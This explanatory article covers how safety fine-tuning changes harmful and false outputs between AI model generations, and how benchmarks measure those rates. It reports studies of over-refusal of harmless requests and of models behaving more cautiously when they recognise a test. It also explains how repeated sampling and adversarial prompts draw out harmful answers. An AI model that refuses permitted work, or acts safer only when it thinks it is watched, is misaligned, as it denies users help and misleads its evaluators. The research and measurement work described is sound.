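# How safety fine-tuning changes harmful and false outputs from one AI model generation to the next

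## What safety fine-tuning is and why its results are disputed

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that aims to reduce harmful or false outputs. Developers repeat it for each new model generation, meaning each released model that succeeds an earlier one from the same developer, and they usually report that the new model behaves better than the old one. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported on its launch page, *GPT-4*, that the model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. But GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 in an audit published a week later by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories in the news. Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster (2023) reported in *Misinformation Monitor* that GPT-4 wrote up all 100 of the false stories they asked for, compared with 80 for GPT-3.5,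 and wrote them more convincingly.

Both results can be right because OpenAI and NewsGuard each chose their own requests and way of judging the answers. A model can improve on one set of requests while getting worse on the other. Understanding how this happens requires some knowledge of what the training involves.

### From base model to product

A language model starts as a base model, a program trained only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. OpenAI says GPT-4's collection includes right and wrong solutions to maths problems, strong and weak reasoning, and statements that contradict each other. A base model can continue any of these. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then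 went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Those two models differ only in their post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential three-step method for post-training. It was used to turn OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

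The first is imitation. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to produce similar answers. This teaches a model to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. But it gives the model no examples of answers to avoid, and doesn't teach it which of two decent answers is better.

Comparisons supply that. For a further set of prompts, about 33,000 in all, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The number has a meaning only through this formula:

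$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers to it, and *r* is the reward model's score. The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for the first answer gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

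Only differences between scores matter, so the score has no natural zero. The formula has no term for truth or safety, which affect the score only to the extent that the people doing the ranking noticed and cared about them. A reward model therefore estimates what one particular group would rather read, and the contractors in that group agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the third step the model writes its own answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leaving aside one extra term, the training maximises

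$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The symbol π stands for the model in training, and π(*y* | *x*) for the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reference model π_ref is the starting point, a frozen copy from the end of the imitation step. *D* is the collection of prompts, and 𝔼 means an average over prompts from *D* and the model's answers to them. The first term inside the brackets is the score, and the second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, with β setting the penalty's strength. If an answer becomes 100 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 4.6, and the answer loses 4.6β points. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability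 distribution differs from another.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. It is most trustworthy on answers like those that people compared, and a model free to chase the score without limit will find strange answers that score well and please nobody. (The extra term, which Ouyang and colleagues added in their main version, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, since the training otherwise lowered its results on some standard language tests.)

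In theory, the objective has an exact solution. Each answer's probability in the ideal model is its starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. With β set to 1, if one answer scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. A finite penalty therefore makes a harmful answer rarer but not impossible. Real training only approximates this solution.

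Researchers call the second and third steps together reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In 2023, people used "post-training" to mean almost only RLHF. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one part of post-training, alongside supervised examples and a newer kind of reinforcement learning. In this newer kind, the reward depends on checking an answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, rather than on people's preferences. Developers use it to train models that reason at length before they reply.

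### How safety enters the reward

A reward model fitted to general preferences is a poor way to make a model safe, because people prefer helpful answers and some users ask for help doing harm. Ouyang and colleagues encountered this conflict and did not resolve it. During training they prioritized helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, but in the final evaluation they asked their contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness.

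For GPT-4, OpenAI added two things. One was a set of prompts that bear on safety, drawn from labelled user traffic, from testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, and from other models. The other was a second reward on top of the usual one. GPT-4 itself, working as a grader, read the prompt, the answer and a written rubric, and sorted the answer into one of four classes:

- a refusal in the desired style
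- a refusal in an undesired style, for example an evasive or rambling one
- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that is not a refusal

The class of response that earns the reward depends on the request. The model should refuse, briefly and without moralising, when asked how to synthesise a dangerous chemical, but it should explain when asked why that chemical is dangerous. OpenAI applied the signal, positive or negative, to allowed requests as well as disallowed ones, because if only refusals of bad requests earned a reward, the easiest way to score highly would be to refuse everything that looked doubtful. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it is the standard side effect of safety training.

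OpenAI later named the general method rule-based rewards. Developers write short propositions about an answer, such as that it is judgmental or that it contains disallowed content, and combine them into rules describing a good answer to each kind of request. A language model then checks the propositions. OpenAI has used such rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The attraction is partly cost. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) points out that safety data labelled by people may need expensive relabelling as models and their uses change. With written rules, developers can edit the rules instead of relabelling the data.

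The reward then measures only what the rubric covers. If no rule mentions fabricated news stories, a fluent one can be graded as safe and get full marks for helpfulness. Training also rewards the model for matching any systematic mistakes the grader makes.

### Harmful outputs and false outputs

A harmful output is a response that a named grader judges to break a stated content policy or give real help towards harm. A false output contains at least one untrue factual claim. The claim may be a hallucination, which the model made up and presents as fact, or an existing falsehood that the model repeats. People use the word "safety" for both categories, but a harmful output can be true and a false one can be harmless.

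A correct synthesis route for the dangerous chemical in the earlier example is harmful but contains nothing false. Training that rewards factual accuracy does not teach the model to withhold the route. If it affects the answer at all, it will correct errors that might have made the route useless.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 answered a question about Elvis Presley incorrectly because it missed the detail that Presley was not the son of an actor. The answer was false but broke no content policy. A grader looking for disallowed content would class it as a safe answer that is not a refusal, which is the best of the four outcomes for an innocent question. No amount of training on that rubric would correct the error.

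The training that produced InstructGPT reduced false outputs more than harmful ones. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs, meaning abusive or hateful text, but only when the prompt asked for respectful language. It did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

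The NewsGuard stories belong to both categories because they are false and OpenAI's usage policies forbid disinformation. A test can easily miss them. A factual quiz measures whether the model answers questions correctly, but these prompts request a falsehood. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote the false story and then added that reliable sources had debunked it, so the problem was not ignorance. A test of refusals would catch this behavior only if it included similar requests.

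### Why successive models are hard to compare

Suppose a new model breaks its developer's content policy half as often as the old one did. Better safety training could explain the drop, but so could several other differences, because developers change more than the safety training between generations.

The new base model may be larger and trained on different data, so it recalls more facts and interprets requests more accurately. It may have been trained to reason, which changes how safety training works. OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to consult a written policy in their reasoning before answering, which a model without such reasoning cannot do in the same way. The new model may also have web search. A model that looks up dates instead of recalling them will get more of them right without any change in its training, though it may also repeat falsehoods from the pages it finds.

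GPT-4 shows how much can change at once between model generations. Over the two years before its release, OpenAI rebuilt its entire training system. The safety work alone included filtering the training documents, consulting more than 50 outside experts, collecting new data on dangerous requests and adding the rule-based reward. The 82% figure reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

One result on the OpenAI launch page helps somewhat to separate the causes. On TruthfulQA, a test built from questions that invite popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF the gap was large. OpenAI says it applied the same process to GPT-3.5, so the training seems to have improved the stronger base model more. If so, the gain cannot be divided neatly between the base model and the training. Measuring each contribution would require the old base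 model with the new safety training and the new base model with the old safety training, and developers have no commercial reason to release either.

The NewsGuard result is hard to blame on safety training for the same reason. Some of the prompts told the model to leave out any evidence against the false story. A model that is better at following instructions will follow that one better too, and will write a more polished story whatever its safety training was like. Arvanitis and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers had expected GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing realistic, targeted content. The audit is evidence of what GPT-4 would write, but it does not show that GPT-4's safety training was worse than GPT-3.5's.

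A model can change while its name stays the same. In 2023, OpenAI told developers that "gpt-4" would point to newer versions (dated updates of the same model) over time, and that anyone who wanted a fixed version should request gpt-4-0314. Two tests of GPT-4 run a few months apart may therefore have tested different versions.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) compared o3 with its successor, GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking to give as much help as it safely could, instead of simply complying or refusing. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is realistic but not clean, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and overall capability. They therefore also trained two models intended to differ only in their safety training.

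OpenAI had meanwhile changed the content policy too. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to refuse requests that came too close to asking for instructions. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier. A question about the methods of car thieves, which the old policy favoured refusing outright, may now get a broad overview of what is commonly known. A grader who holds each model to the policy of its own day is applying two different standards, but applying the new policy to both means judging the older model by rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

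## How rates of harmful and false output are measured

In October 2025 OpenAI published three measurements of an update that made GPT-5 respond better to users with signs of psychosis or mania. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65% drop in unsatisfactory answers in recent live traffic. Clinicians who graded 677 answers to difficult conversations found a 39% drop. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The three figures come from different conversations and graders, and the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two figures compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

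### Choosing the requests and the system

Live traffic is the best guide to how often users get a bad answer, but the relevant conversations are hard to find in it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flags even 0.1% of ordinary messages will raise ten false alarms for every real case, so a failure rate computed from the messages it flags will mostly describe ordinary conversations. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot.

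Hard-case tests use conversations or questions that models tend to get wrong, so testers don't have to search for failures. Failure rates on these tests don't apply to the average conversation, but they do show changes clearly. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a well-known factual test to make *SimpleQA Verified*. When they had to choose between questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. A question chosen because a model missed it is harder for that model than for an equally knowledgeable rival, so such a test favors later models over those three.

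Adversarial prompts are especially hard cases that people or programs write to get past a model's safeguards. The failure rate on them depends on the model's training, the attacker's skill, and whether the attacker wrote the prompts to work against this model or an older one.

Testers also choose whether to test the model alone, through a developer's programming interface, or the product that people use. ChatGPT shows crisis hotlines and passes some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's figure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, also a 65% drop, measures the combined effect of the new model and added safeguards. For factual questions, the main difference between model and product is web search. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test that allowed search and 35% fewer on a test of answering from memory.

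### The main tests

These tests recur in comparisons of successive models:

| Test | What the model gets | What the testers count |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | Openings of sentences from web text, to continue | Continuations that a classifier scores as toxic |
| HarmBench | About 400 requests for behaviour that breaks laws or norms, with or without adversarial prompts | Requests carried out |
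| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | How harmful each answer is, from 0 to 1 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | About 1,300 harmless requests that look harmful | Over-refusals |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions | Truthful answers |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer | Correct, incorrect and unattempted answers |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics | Correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers |

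A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Haas and colleagues classify TruthfulQA as saturated. RealToxicityPrompts has had little room to show improvement since 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic output in under 1% of cases. Failure rates on StrongREJECT are close to zero when testers state the requests plainly and take one answer to each, since even some small models now fail on fewer than 2% of them.

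In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard still vary widely across a pool of up to 192 models. However, the pool includes many small models, and this year's best models are harder to tell apart.

SimpleQA was difficult when it came out in 2024, and GPT-4o got 38% right. On the cleaned-up version, Google DeepMind reported 72% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, which still left room for improvement. The company Artificial Analysis keeps AA-Omniscience difficult by revising it. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed the saturated questions, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. The best accuracy on the new version is 68%. Comparing an old model's score on the original test with a new model's score on the revision therefore understates the progress. OpenAI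 has also changed its test sets between model generations.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Deciding whether an answer does harm takes more judgement than recognising a flat refusal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 paper, attributes this to safety tests being normative: they have to apply some view of what is harmful, whereas capability tests measure how well a model performs, and the same knowledge of chemistry can be used for tutoring or for harm.

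SORRY-Bench, a test of 440 unsafe requests, counts a failure when the answer contains substantial content that directly helps with the request. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran it on small models from Meta and Mistral and found that some answers counted as failures were essentially harmless, such as a mild response to a request for hate speech. They also scored the answers that complied with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. As they fine-tuned the Meta model further on ordinary data, it complied more often, but the average toxicity of those answers barely changed. Some researchers therefore report more than one criterion of success, as in a study of successive generations of Google's Gemma models.

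Experts disagree about hard cases. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models is hard to interpret. Automated graders are cheaper, and testers usually check them against people. SORRY-Bench's grader agrees with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

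Short factual answers are easier to grade. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They checked 300 of their grader's decisions by hand and disagreed with two. They found more problems in the questions and answer key, estimating that about 3% of the questions are ambiguous or have a wrong or disputed answer. Haas and colleagues later found that the grader was inconsistent on hedged replies and near misses, such as when a model calculated 180 stars an hour and the listed answer was 200.

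The type of grader can affect how models rank. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Among the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two tests both used a language model as grader was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked the models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. Part of this effect may come from the free-form answers that such graders are used to score.

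Even with perfect grading, the scoring formula can produce misleading results. R-Judge gives a model records of AI agents at work and has it label each one safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the test's main measure. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

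### What the errors are divided by

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 factual questions, Model A gets 700 right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 100. Model B gets 740 right and 250 wrong, and abstains on 10.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, out of all questions | 20% | 25% | SimpleQA, "incorrect" |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 22% | 25% | SimpleQA, 100% minus "correct given attempted" |
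| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 67% | 96% | AA-Omniscience, "hallucination rate" |
| Right, out of all questions | 70% | 74% | Both, as "correct" or "accuracy" |

On the same answers, B is five points worse by the first measure and 29 points worse by the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include those where it abstained or gave a partial answer, so a rate of 96% doesn't mean that 96% of B's answers are false.

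*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a hallucination rate of 81% and got 39% of the questions right, which works out to wrong answers on about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but got 16% of the questions right, so it gave wrong answers on about 22% of all questions. On the October 2026 revision, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4, though a model that always abstained would score zero.

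To stop models from winning by abstaining or by guessing, test designers combine right and wrong answers into one score. SimpleQA uses the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct out of all questions and the share correct out of attempts. Model A gets 73.7% and B gets 74.4%, so B is ahead. Jackson and colleagues use the Omniscience Index:

$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Here *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstained answers. Model A scores 50 and B scores 49. B has 40 more correct answers but also 50 more incorrect ones, so A ranks higher if the penalty for an incorrect answer is more than 0.8 times the credit for a correct one. The index sets the penalty equal to the credit. Wei and colleagues suggest that users choose a penalty to suit their purpose, and note that the F-score can reward guessing. An extra guess raises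 the F-score whenever the chance of being correct is more than half the current score. For A, that threshold is about 37%.

Error rates depend on the instructions in the prompt as well as on the scoring. Under the AA-Omniscience prompt, admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The research institute Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with a prompt that describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The same model will abstain far less under Epoch AI's prompt, so its error rates on the two tests are not comparable.

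A long response may contain dozens of claims, so the error rate per claim can fall while the share of responses containing an error rises. If an old model writes ten claims per answer, each with a 3% chance of being false, and a new one writes 30, each with a 1.5% chance, the error rate per claim halves. But if the errors are independent, the share of responses with at least one false claim rises from 26% to 36%. SimpleQA avoids this problem by allowing only short answers, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether results on it carry over to long ones.

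### Relative and absolute change

OpenAI reported that, on RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-3.5 produced toxic output 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73% of the time. The rate fell by 5.75 percentage points, which is 89% of the GPT-3.5 rate. The share of non-toxic outputs rose from 93.52% to 99.27%, a relative increase of only 6%.

The relative figure shows how much of a problem went away, and the absolute one shows how many responses changed. A fall from 0.0648% to 0.0073% is also an 89% reduction, but it affects about six responses in 10,000 instead of about six in 100. Percentages also may not show what counted as an error. Google DeepMind's accuracy figures on SimpleQA Verified, 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, imply a 39% cut in questions not answered correctly. Part of that cut could come from fewer abstentions, so false answers didn't necessarily fall by 39%.

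### Asking more than once

Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. If a model complies with a request with probability *c* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-c)^n$$

because (1 − *c*)ⁿ is the probability that every try fails. Cutting *c* from 10% to 2% is a fivefold gain on one try. Over 20 tries, the probability falls from 88% to 33%, which is only a 2.6-fold gain. Over 200 tries it goes from almost 100% to 98%.

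Using a test's average compliance rate in this formula can give a badly wrong result, because *c* differs between requests. If every request works one time in ten, 20 tries at each raise the rate to 88%. If one request in ten always works and the rest never do, the rate stays at 10% after 20 tries. A tester who collects only one answer per request can't tell these cases apart.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how sampling more answers changes the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer. They gave five fairly small open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without adversarial wording, and sampled one answer per request, then 10,000. They counted an answer as harmful if StrongREJECT's grader gave it at least 0.75. With 10,000 answers, 6 to 60 times as many requests got a harmful answer as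 with one. The share rose from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

The extra samples also affected which model looked safer. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to five requests, or 1.6%. After 10,000 samples, the figures were 74% for Llama and 64% for Qwen. Angell and colleagues describe this as a change in the ranking, although the two models had tied on the single try.

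These multiples probably overstate the increase a little. Olmo's 60-fold rise is from a baseline of a single request. The sampling method changed along with the number of tries, since the single answers came from always taking the most probable next piece of text, while the 10,000 were random draws. The formula also applies to the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers are all safe. Still, it would take a lot of grader error to explain a rise to 74%, and even rare harmful answers will turn up when a model is widely used. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a million requests a day will produce one a day on average.

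Chance also affects ordinary comparisons. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. In the most extreme case, the harm rate ranged from 73% to 82%. Small tests add uncertainty too, since a model that passes all of 300 randomly chosen requests may still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

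### Leaked questions and recognised tests

A new model may score well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data. This is more likely for later models, since a published test has had longer to spread. Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of its test questions and keeps the rest private. When it compared scores on the public and private questions across 86 models in October 2026, they differed by an average of 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. That's good evidence against widespread leakage on this test, but not on SimpleQA, whose questions and answers are all public.

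A model that recognises a test could also behave more safely in it than it does with users. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs, the extra caution applied only to one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers then looked for improbable patterns, such as a model passing difficult questions while failing easy ones.

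They caught at least 80% of these selective cases with a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. A model that is extra cautious on every item produces a more ordinary-looking pattern, and catching it requires earlier results from the same model, which a newly released generation doesn't have. These models were also instructed to change their behaviour, and one that did so unprompted might be less obvious about it.

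### Whether safety tests measure safety

A more basic objection is that many safety tests mostly measure a model's capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into one capability score per model, using the weighted mix of results that varied most between models. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means an identical order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

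Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. For TruthfulQA the correlation was 81%, higher than the average of 67.5% between capability tests. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. HarmBench with adversarial prompts had a negative correlation with capability, between −28% and −43%, so more capable models tended to resist these prompts somewhat less well.

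One reply is that if a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, its users still read fewer of them, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models become more capable, and conclude that safety researchers should work on something else. Their finding undermines the claim that safety fine-tuning caused the improvement, without casting doubt on the improvement itself.

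The correlation also depends on the scoring rule. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, on the same questions. One measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 20% correlation. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference on R-Judge, where scores that gave credit for spotting unsafe records rose with general knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly labelled barely rose.

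Later studies with more models support part of the argument. Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests with the same label. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three dimensions to describe eight safety tests: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and a third they call contextual harm. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so a model's record on harmful requests does not reliably predict how often it says false things.

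HarmBench doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Models that refused more of its harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard, and performance on the two tests had a correlation of around −0.7. A lower compliance rate on HarmBench can therefore mean better judgement or just more refusing, and readers need the same model's over-refusal rate to tell which.

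All of these correlations are calculated across models and can be unstable when there are few models. Wang and colleagues at first saw a clear trade-off between two safety tests for AI agents, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

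## Experiments that change only the safety training

To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers train several copies of one base model in different ways and give every copy the same requests. The copies start with the same knowledge and abilities, so any difference in harmful outputs must come from the training or from chance. In these experiments, a fairly small amount of safety training consistently makes a model refuse most openly harmful requests. But it also tends to make the model refuse some harmless ones, and later training on ordinary material can undo much of the gain.

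### Helpful first, then harmless

InstructGPT shows what preference training does when safety is not the main aim. Ouyang and colleagues tested it against GPT-3 on 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They tried three instructions and used Perspective API to score the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

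| Instruction | GPT-3 | Imitation step only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be offensive. The training had made the model better at following instructions, whether good or bad. The drop in made-up content in summaries fits this reading, since a request for a summary implies sticking to the text. Human raters found the imitation-only copy the least toxic but liked its text least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken continuations.

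A month later Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a test of training for both aims, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers made two kinds of comparison. In one, they asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two, which the researchers then treated as the worse answer in training. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

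In a study by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers found models trained only for helpfulness far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were much less harmful and still very helpful. The study measured how often crowdworkers preferred one model's answers to another's, so it doesn't show how often either model complied with harmful requests.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on the harm data did worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. Many early versions of the assistant responded to anything sensitive in the same exaggerated way, such as by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

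Bai and colleagues attribute this to their data. A flat "I can't answer that" probably scores well on provocative requests and is easy to learn. Because the crowdworkers had picked the worst answers, the data also showed little of what a very good reply to a harmful request would look like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem. The researchers wanted a future model, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator", to explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it.

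### How much safety data a model needs

*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second series of open models, describes six copies of one base model trained with different amounts of safety data. Meta trained each one on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

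Over-refusal increased too, though it stayed rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much more common on 210 harmless requests that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, such as asking for the recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

The scores came from Meta's own reward models, which can rate over-refusal as safe. In one example, a user asks for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The copy trained with 10% of the safety data supplies them, the 25% copy objects and offers milder ones, and the 50% copy refuses. Across the three copies, the safety score rises from 0.18 to 0.91 to 0.94, and the helpfulness score falls from 0.66 to 0.48 to 0.41. Meta presents this as a model learning not to write offensive content, but the refusal arguably protects nobody, because people at a roast have agreed to the insults.

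Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) got a large effect from far fewer examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They trained three small open models on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the total, made the models substantially safer on several sets of unsafe prompts, without a significant loss on standard tests of ability. With too many safety examples, the models began refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

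The proportion of safety data may matter more than the number of examples. The Llama 2 copy that first objected to the roast had about 25,000 safety examples, which was also about 3% of its data. This is only one case, though, and the two studies used different graders. One of Bianchi and colleagues' graders often wrongly rated helpful answers as harmful, so it probably favoured refusals.

Later work confirms that a few hundred examples are enough to train a model to refuse openly harmful requests, and also finds that the wording of the refusals affects how many harmless requests it refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Some were trained on answers that only stated a refusal, and others on answers that only gave reasons for refusing. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench test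 and with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from XSTest.

| Safety examples | Statement only: harmful | Statement only: harmless | Reasons only: harmful | Reasons only: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% | 2% | 71% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% | 3% | 71% |

The first 256 examples brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero. For copies trained on refusal statements, further examples mostly increased refusals of harmless requests, and with 2,048 examples these copies answered only 16% of them. Copies trained on the reasons alone avoided this decline. Copies trained on both the statement and the reasons still answered only 36–39% of harmless requests, so the refusal statement itself seems to cause much of the problem. Even the best copy refused a quarter of these harmless requests.

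### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. A model trained this way explains its refusals and suggests alternatives, which is close to the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues had wanted. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training depends too much on how harmful a request sounds. In their example, o3 fully answered one question about igniting fireworks but refused outright to answer another that sought the same information, because the second sounded more suspicious.

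The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request together with OpenAI's written policy. It responds with a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and alternatives. A second model removes unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers when given the request but not the policy.

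The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward that combines two scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Here *s* is the safety score, which is 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy, 1 for full compliance, and in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score, *h*, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a well-reasoned refusal and useful alternatives.

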